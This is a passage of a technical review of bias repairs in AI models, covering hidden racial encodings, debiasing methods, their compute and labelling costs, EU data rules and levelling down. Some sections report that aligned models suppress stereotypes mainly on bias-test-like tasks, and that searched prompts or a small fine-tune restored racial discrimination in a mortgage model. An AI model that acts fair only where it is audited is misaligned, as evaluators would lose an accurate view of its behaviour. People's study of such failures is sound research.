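A model can be fair even when its features encode the protected attribute. A search engine needs information about gender to answer a question about pregnancy, and to avoid a stereotype, a model may need to detect that a question concerns race.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment, the post-training meant to make a model follow human values, reduced explicit bias in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model but increased implicit bias. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". Biased answers to these prompts fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% after it. Implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Random pairing would give 50% biased answers, and the model's rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

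To look for a cause, Sun and colleagues took the internal state for "black" or "white" from aligned and unaligned versions of a smaller Llama 3 model and inserted it into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word meant a race or a colour. States from the aligned version favoured "colour", while states from the unaligned version favoured neither answer strongly. The researchers suggest that alignment suppresses stereotypes only when the model represents the input as being about race.

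They then used LoRA to train the smaller model on 431 examples that treated the two words as races. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 of 32 layers worked equally well and reduced biased answers on BBQ questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%.

The pairing test may partly measure associations with colours, though. When the prompts said the words were colours, the aligned 70-billion-weight model gave 93.6% biased pairings, but with names such as DeShawn and Jake it gave only 38.5%. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. Still, the BBQ result doesn't depend on that choice, and it shows that making a model more aware of race can reduce bias.

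### Equal mortgage decisions from different internal states

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, reports the most direct test of whether a hidden attribute can affect decisions. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same income, credit score, loan and county within each pair. One applicant had a name associated with white Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. They tested the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that was trained to follow instructions.

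Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

The internal states did differ. The researchers took the state h at the end of each application and averaged the difference over all pairs, separately for each layer:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_white)

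The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could matter, they added a multiple of it to the states of individual applications:

h′ = h + α · μ

They tried this on 32 applications with white names that Gemma had approved. An α of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost every approval into a denial. When they took μ from a late layer and added it at layer 24, an α of 10 was enough to reverse all 32.

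These reversals required a large change to the model's state. At layer 24, μ is about 1% of the size of a typical state, so multiplying it by 40 adds a vector roughly 40% as large as the state. The late-layer μ is much longer, which may explain why a smaller α was enough there. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also shorter, so they changed the state less. A random vector as long as μ would be a stricter control.

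The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If Gemma simply linked Black names with credit risk, pushing rejected Black applicants towards the white average should have produced approvals, but rarely did. In Qwen2.5, another open model, the push mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names instead. In Llama 3.1, it made the output incoherent.

Tripathy and Buckmann also brought bias back without directly changing the model's internal states. An automated search found prompts that produced a racial gap in approval rates without asking for racial discrimination. With the most effective prompt, Gemma approved 37.6% of white names and 10.0% of Black names, though that prompt told it to consider names. The least successful of four searches produced a gap of 1.8 points. A very small further fine-tune designed to produce discrimination also brought bias back. That result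 alone is weak evidence of hidden associations, because any model that can read names could probably learn to discriminate by them. A comparison with a model that lacks those associations would show whether they made the training easier.

The setting was artificial, with synthetic applications in which only the name indicated race, and Gemma had to answer with one of two letters. Lenders don't normally use a chat model alone to judge credit risk. Gemma also approved every application before instruction training, so the experiment can't show that this training hid an earlier bias. It does show that a model's internal states can differ by race even when its decisions don't, and that this difference can change a decision under a strong intervention.

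### Suppression in other models

The same mismatch appears in models that take pictures and text. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines cases where a worker's gender is unclear and the model has to choose one. Some models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female internally but answered "male". The opposite mismatch never occurred. The pattern existed before alignment, and alignment amplified it. An audit of the answers would miss the internal association, but software that uses a model's features directly could still inherit it.

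Suppression can also depend on whether a task looks like a test of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares models on several tasks, using a score on which 0.5 is neutral and higher values mean more stereotyping. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, well on the anti-stereotype side, yet aligned models still showed stereotypes on tasks that didn't resemble a bias test. Grok 4.1 averaged above 0.82 and rarely refused to answer. Weeber and colleagues found a similar split between explicit and less explicit tests. An engineer who uses BBQ to guide a repair should therefore also test the model on tasks with a different format, because its outputs may be equal across groups only on questions like those in BBQ.

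### Training a new classifier on repaired features

The best evidence that a repair can reach the features comes from Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*. Their method trains a compact module that turns a frozen backbone's features into new ones, together with a classifier that uses them. The loss is

α · (prediction loss − dependence on the label) + (1 − α) · (dependence on the attribute among people with the same label)

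The researchers measure dependence using distance covariance, which compares how far apart people are in the features with whether they belong to different groups. It is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent.

Shi and colleagues also prove that low dependence limits what a replacement classifier can do. With two groups that make up shares p and q of a class, the gap between their average scores in that class satisfies

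gap ≤ M / (2pq) · √D

Here D is the squared distance covariance within the class, and M caps how sharply the classifier can respond to small differences in the features. For groups of equal size, the limit is 2M√D. If one group is 10% of the class, the limit rises to about 5.6M√D, so the guarantee is almost three times weaker. Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions adds further error.

To test whether the repair lasted, they froze the module, discarded its classifier and trained a new classifier without any fairness term. The table shows the accuracy gap between groups, combined over the classes, in percentage points.

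| Task and attribute | Original model | Repaired model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, dialect | 38.95 | 10.47 | 10.93 |
| Wavy hair in CelebA, sex | 29.14 | 3.49 | 5.49 |
| Occupation from biographies, gender | 15.59 | 9.01 | 9.52 |
| Income, sex | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Bank customers, age | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.73 |

In the three tasks with large gaps, the new classifier kept 92% to 98% of the improvement. On the bank data, it was less fair than the original model. The biographies were an exception on a second measure, the largest difference between the groups' score distributions, which fell from 6.67 to 6.24 with the repair but rose to 6.83 with the new classifier. A few CelebA tests on hair colour and skin tone, all with small initial gaps, also ended worse than before the repair.

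These results show that ordinary training on the same task made little use of whatever information about sex remained in the features. They don't prove that sex can't be recovered from the features, because the new classifier wasn't trained to recover it. A classifier trained to predict sex would be a harder test.

The guarantee also depends on which label the features are used to predict. Suppose the repaired features of a hiring screen record only whether someone is qualified, so they are identical for qualified men and qualified women. In this example, 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified. An engineer reuses the features to predict who will stay for two years, and the new classifier learns from a skewed dataset to treat qualifications as a sign of staying. If qualifications are actually unrelated to staying, the classifier will be right about 60% of the men who stay but only 40% of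 the women who stay.

### Further training on another task

Engineers who reuse a model usually train its backbone as well, which could undo the repair. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They first trained it to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then replaced the final layer and trained the whole network on other posts, without the penalty.

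The posts came from two websites, Gab and Stormfront. The researchers measured how far the false alarm rate for sentences mentioning each group was from the overall rate, then added up these differences across groups. A lower total means fairer results.

| Later training data | No earlier training | Earlier training, no repair | Earlier training with repair | Repair during later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
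| More Gab posts, after Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab posts, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront posts, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The repair clearly lasted when the later posts came from the same dataset. When they came from the other website, the earlier training itself accounted for most of the improvement, and the repair added less than two points, which is within the variation between runs. Repairing the model during the later training worked much better in every case.

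Results for other biases were mixed. When a model was first debiased for dialect on one set of tweets and then trained on another, the share of tweets in African American English that it left unflagged rose from 79.0% to 81.2%. Debiasing directly on the second dataset didn't help. But when the later task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, RoBERTa was more biased after the earlier training, even with the repair, than without any earlier training (9.3 against 8.0).

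Freezing the repaired backbone to preserve the repair reduced bias in only one of three cases and made the classifier less accurate in all three. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier with fewer weights to train relies more on simple, spurious cues. They also suggest that the repair can survive ordinary training because small changes to the repaired network's weights had little effect on how much it relied on words that name groups. Later training was therefore less likely to restore that reliance.

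Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also used RoBERTa but found almost no lasting benefit. They used Sent-Debias to reduce gender bias in the model's embeddings, then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from more than 400,000 biographies. Afterwards it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even when they applied Sent-Debias at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of gender gaps across occupations was almost the same as without it (correlation 0.96).

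The fine-tuning data explained most of the gaps. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's accuracy to men's. A reduction in the original model's bias as large as Sent-Debias achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% increase in that ratio. Yet balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the gaps, presumably because the biographies also described men and women differently.

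Steed and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Jin's team, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned. The repairs also differed, in that Jin's team trained the whole network to make fairer decisions on a related task, which later training could build on, while Sent-Debias changed the embeddings without training the network to use them. A repair is probably most likely to last if it trains the network on something close to the later task and the later data don't reintroduce the bias.

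### Evidence from newer language models

*GRADIEND* (2025) describes a method for debiasing a trained model and tests applying it before and after fine-tuning on a language-understanding task. When fine-tuning followed debiasing, GPT-2 lost the benefit, while DistilBERT kept it. For most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced bias and the method added little. The test left out the larger models based on LLaMA, so it does not show whether debiasing lasts in them.

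*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* draws a more optimistic conclusion from its success in moving a correction from the base versions of Llama and Mistral to their instruction-tuned versions. The paper infers that once a base model is unbiased, models fine-tuned from it will be essentially unbiased too. However, the experiment added the correction after instruction tuning:

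final weights = base + change from tuning + correction

If developers corrected the base model first, tuning would start from different weights and could change them differently, perhaps cancelling the correction. The experiment shows that a correction can be moved between related models, but not that it would remain after tuning.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't overwrite a correction stored in them. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's bias before prompting correlated with its bias afterwards, at 0.94 or higher for gender in pronoun tests. The effect of a correction to the weights may well persist through prompting too.

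Operators who often fine-tune a repaired model could check its internal states for early signs that bias is returning. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measured whether fine-tuning moved sentences about a group closer to negative descriptions, such as "This person is unreliable." Because fine-tuning changes the whole feature space, they compared models using each sentence's similarity to 1,000 fixed sentences. The shift, which takes about three minutes to measure, tracked the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings. But for Gemma with LoRA, the correlation on one benchmark was only −0.04, so an operator would still need to test the outputs.

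### What this means for each route

An add-on module only hides a bias, since anyone who can detach the module gets the biased model back. Later training can also weaken an attached module, as happened to the ADELE adapters, unless the operator freezes the module's weights. If the operator updates the underlying model, the module will receive features unlike those it was trained on and may no longer correct them properly.

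A model debiased by fine-tuning has no separate module to remove, although someone who has the LoRA correction can subtract it. The greater risk is that another team will fine-tune the model further and overwrite the repair without noticing. Debiasing after that further fine-tuning avoids this, but in the *GRADIEND* tests it sometimes slightly reduced task performance. Debiasing beforehand saves repeated work when many teams build on the same model, but each team then has to check its own fine-tuned version for bias.

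A student trained from random weights contains no copy of its teacher, so removing or subtracting anything from it cannot recover the teacher's bias. The student can still learn the attribute independently, and correcting only its outputs may leave its features unchanged. Gupta and colleagues' role-reversal student wrote more balanced text than a plain student, but classifiers built on its features were no fairer. MFD directly makes the groups' features more similar, so its students should remain fairer when given a new final layer, at least for the same labels. None of these experiments trained a debiased student on a different task. The closest evidence, from RoBERTa, suggests that a student would keep part of its repair when trained on similar data but could lose most of it on data that reintroduce the bias.

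## What each route needs in computing, labels and access

Engineers may have to debias a model again after each round of further training. The table compares typical versions of each route.

| Route | Training compute | Added cost at each use | Protected-attribute labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | High if the student starts from random weights | None, and a saving if the student is smaller | Usually in training; word lists can replace them for text | Teacher's outputs, sometimes its features, and training data |
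| Add-on module | Low to moderate | 20–30% in two tests of adapters and LoRA | Usually in training, sometimes in use | Usually the weights; a filter after the model needs only its outputs |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Moderate | None | In training, for a small validation set, or not at all | Weights and some suitable data |
| Retraining the final layer | Very low | None | Usually for a small balanced dataset | Backbone features and a small dataset |

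### What one training step costs

A forward pass computes the model's output for one example. In training, a backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's input, which is needed to compute the gradients for earlier layers, and with respect to each layer's weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as the forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone.

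The next table uses one forward pass through the original model as its unit.

| Repair | Calculation for one example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1 forward + 2 backward | 3 |
| LoRA or adapters in every layer | 1 forward + about 1 backward | about 2 |
| Student the same size as the teacher | 3 for the student + 1 for the teacher | 4 |
| Student half the teacher's size | 1.5 for the student + 1 for the teacher | 2.5 |
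| Final layer, with stored features | 1 forward pass when first storing the features | almost 0 per step |

LoRA takes about a third less compute than full fine-tuning because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Gupta and colleagues' role-reversal method takes more compute than plain distillation because the teacher has to process both the original and the swapped sentence to produce each corrected target.

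Repairing only the last layer takes little computing because a frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same picture, so the engineer can compute them once and reuse them in every step. In ResNet-50, a forward pass takes roughly 4 billion multiplications, while a training step for a two-class last layer takes about 12,000. The engineer can't reuse features if training randomly crops or flips the pictures, because each version has different features.

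Training a filter placed after a frozen model, such as FairFil, also requires no backward pass through that model. A module at the input, such as GEEP's new word embeddings, can be just as small, but training it requires a backward pass through the whole network.

Memory can be a tighter limit than computing time. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Full fine-tuning with Adam, a common training algorithm, typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, because it also stores gradients and running averages. A separate teacher of the same size adds another 14 gigabytes, but self-distillation with LoRA doesn't need a second copy of the model.

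### Is distillation the most expensive route?

In their survey, Parraga and colleagues call distillation "typically much more expensive" than other two-step training, but give no measurements. The arithmetic supports this claim when the student starts from random weights, although the teacher isn't the main source of the extra computation.

Suppose a same-size student needs 50 passes through the training data, while fine-tuning the original model needs three. For each training example, distillation then takes 50 × 4 = 200 units of computation and fine-tuning takes 3 × 3 = 9. The teacher accounts for only 50 of the 200 units. If the engineer stores the teacher's outputs from the first pass, the teacher accounts for 1 unit and the total falls to 151. Training the same network from scratch without a teacher would take 150.

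Distillation may need less computing when the student starts from the teacher's weights, since a short training run may be enough. FairDi's student reuses a frozen backbone and trains only a final layer. If a company already plans to distil its model into a smaller one, adding a fairness term may require little extra computing.

Fine-tuning can also take a lot of computing. The random search by Savani and colleagues has to test many altered copies of the network, and Fair-GRPO has to generate a set of pictures for every prompt. Tuning the settings multiplies the computing needed. An engineer can try a hundred penalty strengths on a final layer in the time one full training run takes.

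Saito and colleagues report the largest measured difference in training time between two repairs of the same model. They trained LLaDA for 938 steps on eight H200 graphics processors. Supervised fine-tuning took 5 minutes, self-distillation took 951, and self-distillation with an added fairness term took 956. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced bias more under most text-generation settings.

This 190-fold difference came mainly from generating text, not from the teacher. Self-distillation first had the model generate 256 tokens for each example, which took most of the time, while fine-tuning used answers of only five tokens. Reinforcement learning also needs time to generate text, whichever route it belongs to.

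### When a smaller student pays for itself

A detachable module slows the model for as long as it is attached. In tests by Saito and colleagues, an evaluation took 22–24% longer with LoRA corrections attached, possibly because of the extra matrix multiplications in each adapted layer. Merging the corrections into the model's weights would remove this slowdown, but FairNet can't do so because it corrects only some inputs.

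A smaller student needs less computing each time someone uses it. Suppose an engineer has 100,000 training examples and trains a half-size student with 20 passes through them. If one use of the original model takes one unit of computing and each training example takes 2.5 units per pass, training the student takes 5 million units. A LoRA repair with two passes takes 400,000 units, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. The student saves half a unit per use, so it makes up the extra 4.6 million units after 9.2 million uses.

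A photo service processing a million pictures a day would reach that point in just over nine days, while a hiring screen receiving 50,000 applications a year would need 184 years. The saving may also make debiasing harder, since Cheng and colleagues found that debiasing transferred best between networks of similar size.

### Which repairs need protected-attribute labels

Most debiasing methods for images or personal records, including MFD, FairDi and fairness penalties, require a protected attribute label for each person during training. Adversarial training also requires these labels for its second network, although Parraga and colleagues note that the model doesn't need them once trained. FairIF needs them only for a small validation set.

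Methods for text often use a word list instead. ADELE and the role-reversal method can swap "mother" and "father" without knowing anything about the people who wrote the text. This works only when words express the attribute.

A few repairs, such as the random adjustment by Hardt and colleagues and the most effective version of FairNet, need the attribute each time someone uses the model.

Other methods, such as automatic feature reweighting, need no group labels for training, but engineers still need them to check whether the repair worked. If a hiring screen correctly classifies 80% of 100 qualified people from each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,400 qualified people from each group.

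### What EU law allows

European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so labels for them fall under the ordinary rules. A company that wants to use racial labels to correct a hiring screen needs a specific legal basis.

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now provides one. Article 10(5) of the original Act gave a narrower permission that covered only providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of other AI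 systems and models.

The regulation's preamble explains that deployers' own actions can also cause bias, and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

A company may use special-category data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the company applies strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
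- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The article doesn't oblige them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope.

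High-risk systems are subject to separate duties on bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the high-risk rules for areas such as employment will now apply from 2 December 2027. The permission to process data already applies, partly so that providers can prepare.

The conditions affect the choice of repair. If swapped text corrects a language model well enough, a company will find it hard to justify collecting people's racial data. Because of the deletion rule, a team that fine-tunes the repaired model a year later might have to collect new labels to test it. The ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to send sensitive labels to an outside engineer.

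### Training with labels the developer cannot see

Two parties can sometimes divide the work so that the developer never receives the demographic labels. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025), Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues tested this with a developer who holds pictures and task labels, and a compliance officer who holds similar pictures and gender labels. Both have the same frozen vision model. They exchange LoRA corrections, but not their data or the final layers that turn features into predictions.

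The researchers tried three methods:

- **Unlearning:** the officer trains a correction that makes the model better at recognising gender. The developer subtracts a scaled version of it from the model, then trains a task correction.
- **Adversarial training:** the two take turns. The officer trains a correction that makes gender harder to recognise, and the developer trains the task correction with the officer's correction attached.
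- **Orthogonality:** the officer trains a gender correction as in unlearning. The developer uses it only in a penalty that discourages the task correction from changing the weights in similar directions.

With orthogonality, the finished model doesn't contain the officer's correction. The published formula for the penalty looks wrong, because the penalty is smallest when the matching columns of the two corrections have a dot product of 1, and orthogonal columns have a dot product of 0. This is probably a misprint, but if the code used the same formula, the method's name would be inaccurate.

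The experiments adapted a general-purpose model with 86.6 million weights to four tasks. The table gives the percentage-point gap between men and women in the share of positive cases that the model recognised.

| Training | Bald | Over 40 | Smiling | Wearing a hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.3 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Unlearning | 42.9 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial | 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
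| Orthogonality | 1.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Orthogonality almost eliminated the gap for baldness and slightly improved balanced accuracy on all four tasks. It made little difference to the gaps for age and smiling.

The baldness result is much less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that the test data contained only about three bald women, so the original gap could depend on one or two people. The rates also imply that the adversarial model closed the gap by labelling about 300 women as bald, nearly all wrongly.

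The privacy protection is incomplete too. A correction trained to recognise gender contains information about how to do so, which a developer with a few labelled pictures could probably use to build a gender classifier. Kamalaruban and colleagues leave stronger protection, such as adding noise to the shared corrections, to future work. Article 4a doesn't mention model corrections, so it is unclear how its ban on access by other parties would apply to a correction that revealed something about individuals.

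### Repair through a text-only interface

Many companies use a model through an interface that returns only text, so they can't change its weights, insert a module or read its features. They therefore can't use last-layer retraining, LoRA or MFD. If the provider offers fine-tuning on uploaded examples, a customer could supply balanced text but usually couldn't add a custom fairness penalty.

A student language model can be trained on text that the teacher generates, without the teacher's weights or output probabilities, although Parraga and colleagues write that training a student is impossible without them. This text lacks the detailed information in the probabilities and may contain the teacher's bias. A customer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but 1,000 answers would leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a probability of 35%. Repeating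 this for every word would be impractical.

The customer can also change the prompt, or check and rewrite the answers before anyone sees them. Prompting needs no training, but Parraga and colleagues warn that added instructions can bring unwanted context into the answer. Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt-based remedy that worked consistently. If the model returns a yes-or-no decision, the customer can still use the random adjustment by Hardt and colleagues, though it can cause levelling down.

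### Repairing a released model without its training data

An engineer may have a model's weights but not the data used to train it. This is common with distilled models that companies release. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses substitute text, called proxy data, to estimate which changes would damage the distilled model's existing abilities.

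The repair also needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If θ is the student's original weights and L the loss on these pairs, the new weights are

θ_new = θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L

G measures how strongly a change in each direction would affect the model's outputs on the proxy data. The number β sets the size of the repair, λ prevents extreme changes, and I is the identity matrix. If two weights have the same gradient, but G is 9 for the first and 0 for the second, then with λ at 1 the first changes a tenth as much as the second, because changing it would disturb the model's other behaviour more.

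The researchers tested student models with 120 million to 1.2 billion weights and used 10,000 proxy examples to estimate G. In each pair, the preferred answer was either the true one or the one that described ethical behaviour, such as repaying borrowed money instead of keeping it. On held-out pairs, scores improved by 1.6–8.6%, while perplexity on other text rose by at most 1.56%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms of odds. The largest percentage gain in truthfulness was a change from 5.25 to 4.93, or a fall of about 27% in the underlying odds. The tests also compared the likelihood of prepared answers, not what the models wrote freely.

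Shubham and colleagues did not measure bias between groups. An engineer could try the same method with pairs of stereotyped and neutral answers, which would not require protected-attribute labels for individual people. No one has tested whether this would reduce stereotypes without harming other abilities.

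## Side effects on accuracy, other abilities and other groups

A repair can close the gap between two groups without helping anyone. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants from each group go through the hiring screen, which passes 90% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B. If an engineer changes the screen to pass only 70% of those in group A, the gap falls to zero, but the screen rejects 200 more qualified people in group A and passes no more in group B. This is called levelling down, and the random adjustment by Hardt and colleagues came close to it.

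The example assumes that the company has room for everyone who passes. If it interviews a fixed number of people, some of the freed places may go to group B, which would move opportunities from one group to the other. This kind of transfer doesn't happen in medical diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis for one patient doesn't improve anyone else's.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared existing fairness methods with ordinary training. The image networks were trained on CelebA to recognise 13 attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. The methods included oversampling, fairness penalties, adversarial training and adding generated pictures. All of them lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the gap narrowed because the sex with higher accuracy lost more.

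To explain this, the researchers split each group's error on new pictures into three parts. N comes from inconsistent labels, B from the network's inability to fit the training data, and V from the difference between training pictures and new ones. The gap in error between groups A and B is then

gap = | (N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B) |

A large image network fits nearly every training picture, so both B terms are close to zero. Each CelebA picture has only one label, so the N terms drop out too. That leaves |V_A − V_B|, which a penalty computed on the training pictures can't measure.

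Yet the fairness scores in these tests improved. Random guesses and constant answers satisfy equalized odds perfectly, so making a network's predictions noisier can narrow the gap.

A penalty can also reward levelling down directly. Take two equally large groups with average losses L_A and L_B, where L_B is higher:

total loss = (L_A + L_B)/2 + α (L_B − L_A)

Raising L_A by 1 adds 0.5 to the first term and subtracts α from the second. If α is above 0.5, the total falls, so making results worse for group A lowers the loss. Lowering L_B by 1 would reduce the total by more, 0.5 + α, but if training can't achieve that, it can still lower the loss by levelling down.

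Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. They substituted generated pictures for new photographs, making each one by blending several similar pictures with the same label. One version of the method added generated pictures for everyone. An adaptive version found the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out pictures and added generated pictures for that group. The table shows averages over 32 attributes, in per cent, for groups defined by both sex and label.

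| Training | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Generated pictures for everyone | 87.3 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| Generated pictures for the worst group | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

Targeting the worst group raised its accuracy by more than six points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. In a smaller test, with 10,000 training pictures and only two groups, men and women, the lower of the two groups' accuracies rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%. The equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 points to 25.0, so the change would look harmful if judged by the gap alone.

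The methods that levelled down all build fairness into the first training run, so their results don't directly apply to repairs of trained networks. Some repairs did better on CelebA. Fine-tuning the final layer greatly raised worst-group accuracy in Sulaiman and Roy's tests, and MFD raised accuracy for the worse-served sex. However, those accuracy figures were calculated by counting people with a rare label separately or giving them extra weight, whereas the 13-attribute comparison averaged over all men and all women.

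A repair can look like a success or like levelling down, depending on how the researcher draws the groups. Suppose 2% of men are blond, and a repair raises accuracy from 40% to 80% for blond men but lowers it from 99% to 95% for other men. Worst-group accuracy doubles, but accuracy for men as a whole falls from 97.8% to 94.7%.

### Equal results or a minimum for everyone

In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell objected that fairness research accepts levelling down without justifying it. They proposed "levelling up" instead. An engineer chooses a measure that matters, such as the share of qualified people a screen passes, and requires every group to reach a minimum:

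M(a) ≥ t for every group a

With t at 80%, the engineer has to raise group B's rate by 10 points, and lowering group A's rate doesn't help. The rule still allows some harm to group A, since its rate could fall from 90% to 80%.

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied that a minimum can miss part of the injustice. They imagine a world in which 95% of people have enough of some good, but the remaining 5% all belong to the same group. They argue that a minimum suits people who want harm to be small in every group, while people who object to harm being concentrated in one group still need a test of equality. A screen that passed 95% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B would meet the 80% minimum, yet qualified members of group B would be four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Hertweck and colleagues concede that a test of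 equality brings back the risk of levelling down.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas. It suggests requiring equal results, provided no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (The published sentence has "better off", but the argument only works with "worse off".) Group A's rate then can't fall below 90%, so group B's must reach 90% too. If no available repair achieves that, the engineer has to accept a gap or give up the guarantee to group A. The guarantee is also strict enough to have ruled out MFD's result on CelebA, where the better-served sex lost 6 points and the worse-served sex gained almost 10.

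The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose a standard that allows such exchanges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. Levelling down doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't help the disadvantaged group. Someone still has to decide how large a loss is unreasonable.

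Defenders of equality often reply that they also value people's welfare, so they can call levelling down better in one respect and worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, this reply works only if equality has a very small weight. In the hiring example, suppose the value of an outcome is the sum of the two pass rates minus w times the gap. The original screen scores 90 + 70 − 20w, and the levelled-down one scores 140. The second is better whenever w exceeds 1, so anyone who rejects levelling down has to keep w at or below 1. The same limit applies to the fairness penalty, since an α of 0.5 on the average loss corresponds to a w of 1 on the sum.

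An agency might have a duty to treat two groups equally, whatever the outcome. That could justify equality that benefits nobody, but it is hard to defend to the 200 rejected applicants. On any of the other views, an engineer needs each group's results before and after the repair, which can't be worked out from the gap between the groups alone.

### Fine-tuning and self-distillation on the same questions

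Saito and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of two methods, using each to debias three diffusion language models (LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream). Both methods used the same 10,000 Open-BBQ questions and stored every change as a LoRA correction, but the models learned different things from those questions under each method.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the correct answer, such as the option that the person "can't be determined". In self-distillation, the model wrote its own reasoning and answer by filling in masked words over many steps. A frozen copy of the original, biased model acted as the teacher, using later, more complete stages of this text to predict the words still missing. The model being trained learned to match those predictions from an earlier stage. The teacher never received the correct answer.

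The table gives the average bias score on ambiguous questions across eleven social categories; a score of zero is ideal. The other columns show percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Model and training | Bias score | Mathematics | Instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, original | 0.171 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
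| LLaDA, fine-tuned | 0.030 | 75.1 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| LLaDA, self-distilled | 0.108 | 71.8 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5, original | 0.180 | 75.8 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5, fine-tuned | 0.038 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, self-distilled | 0.110 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 54.9 |
| Dream, original | 0.138 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| Dream, fine-tuned | 0.001 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Dream, self-distilled | 0.135 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

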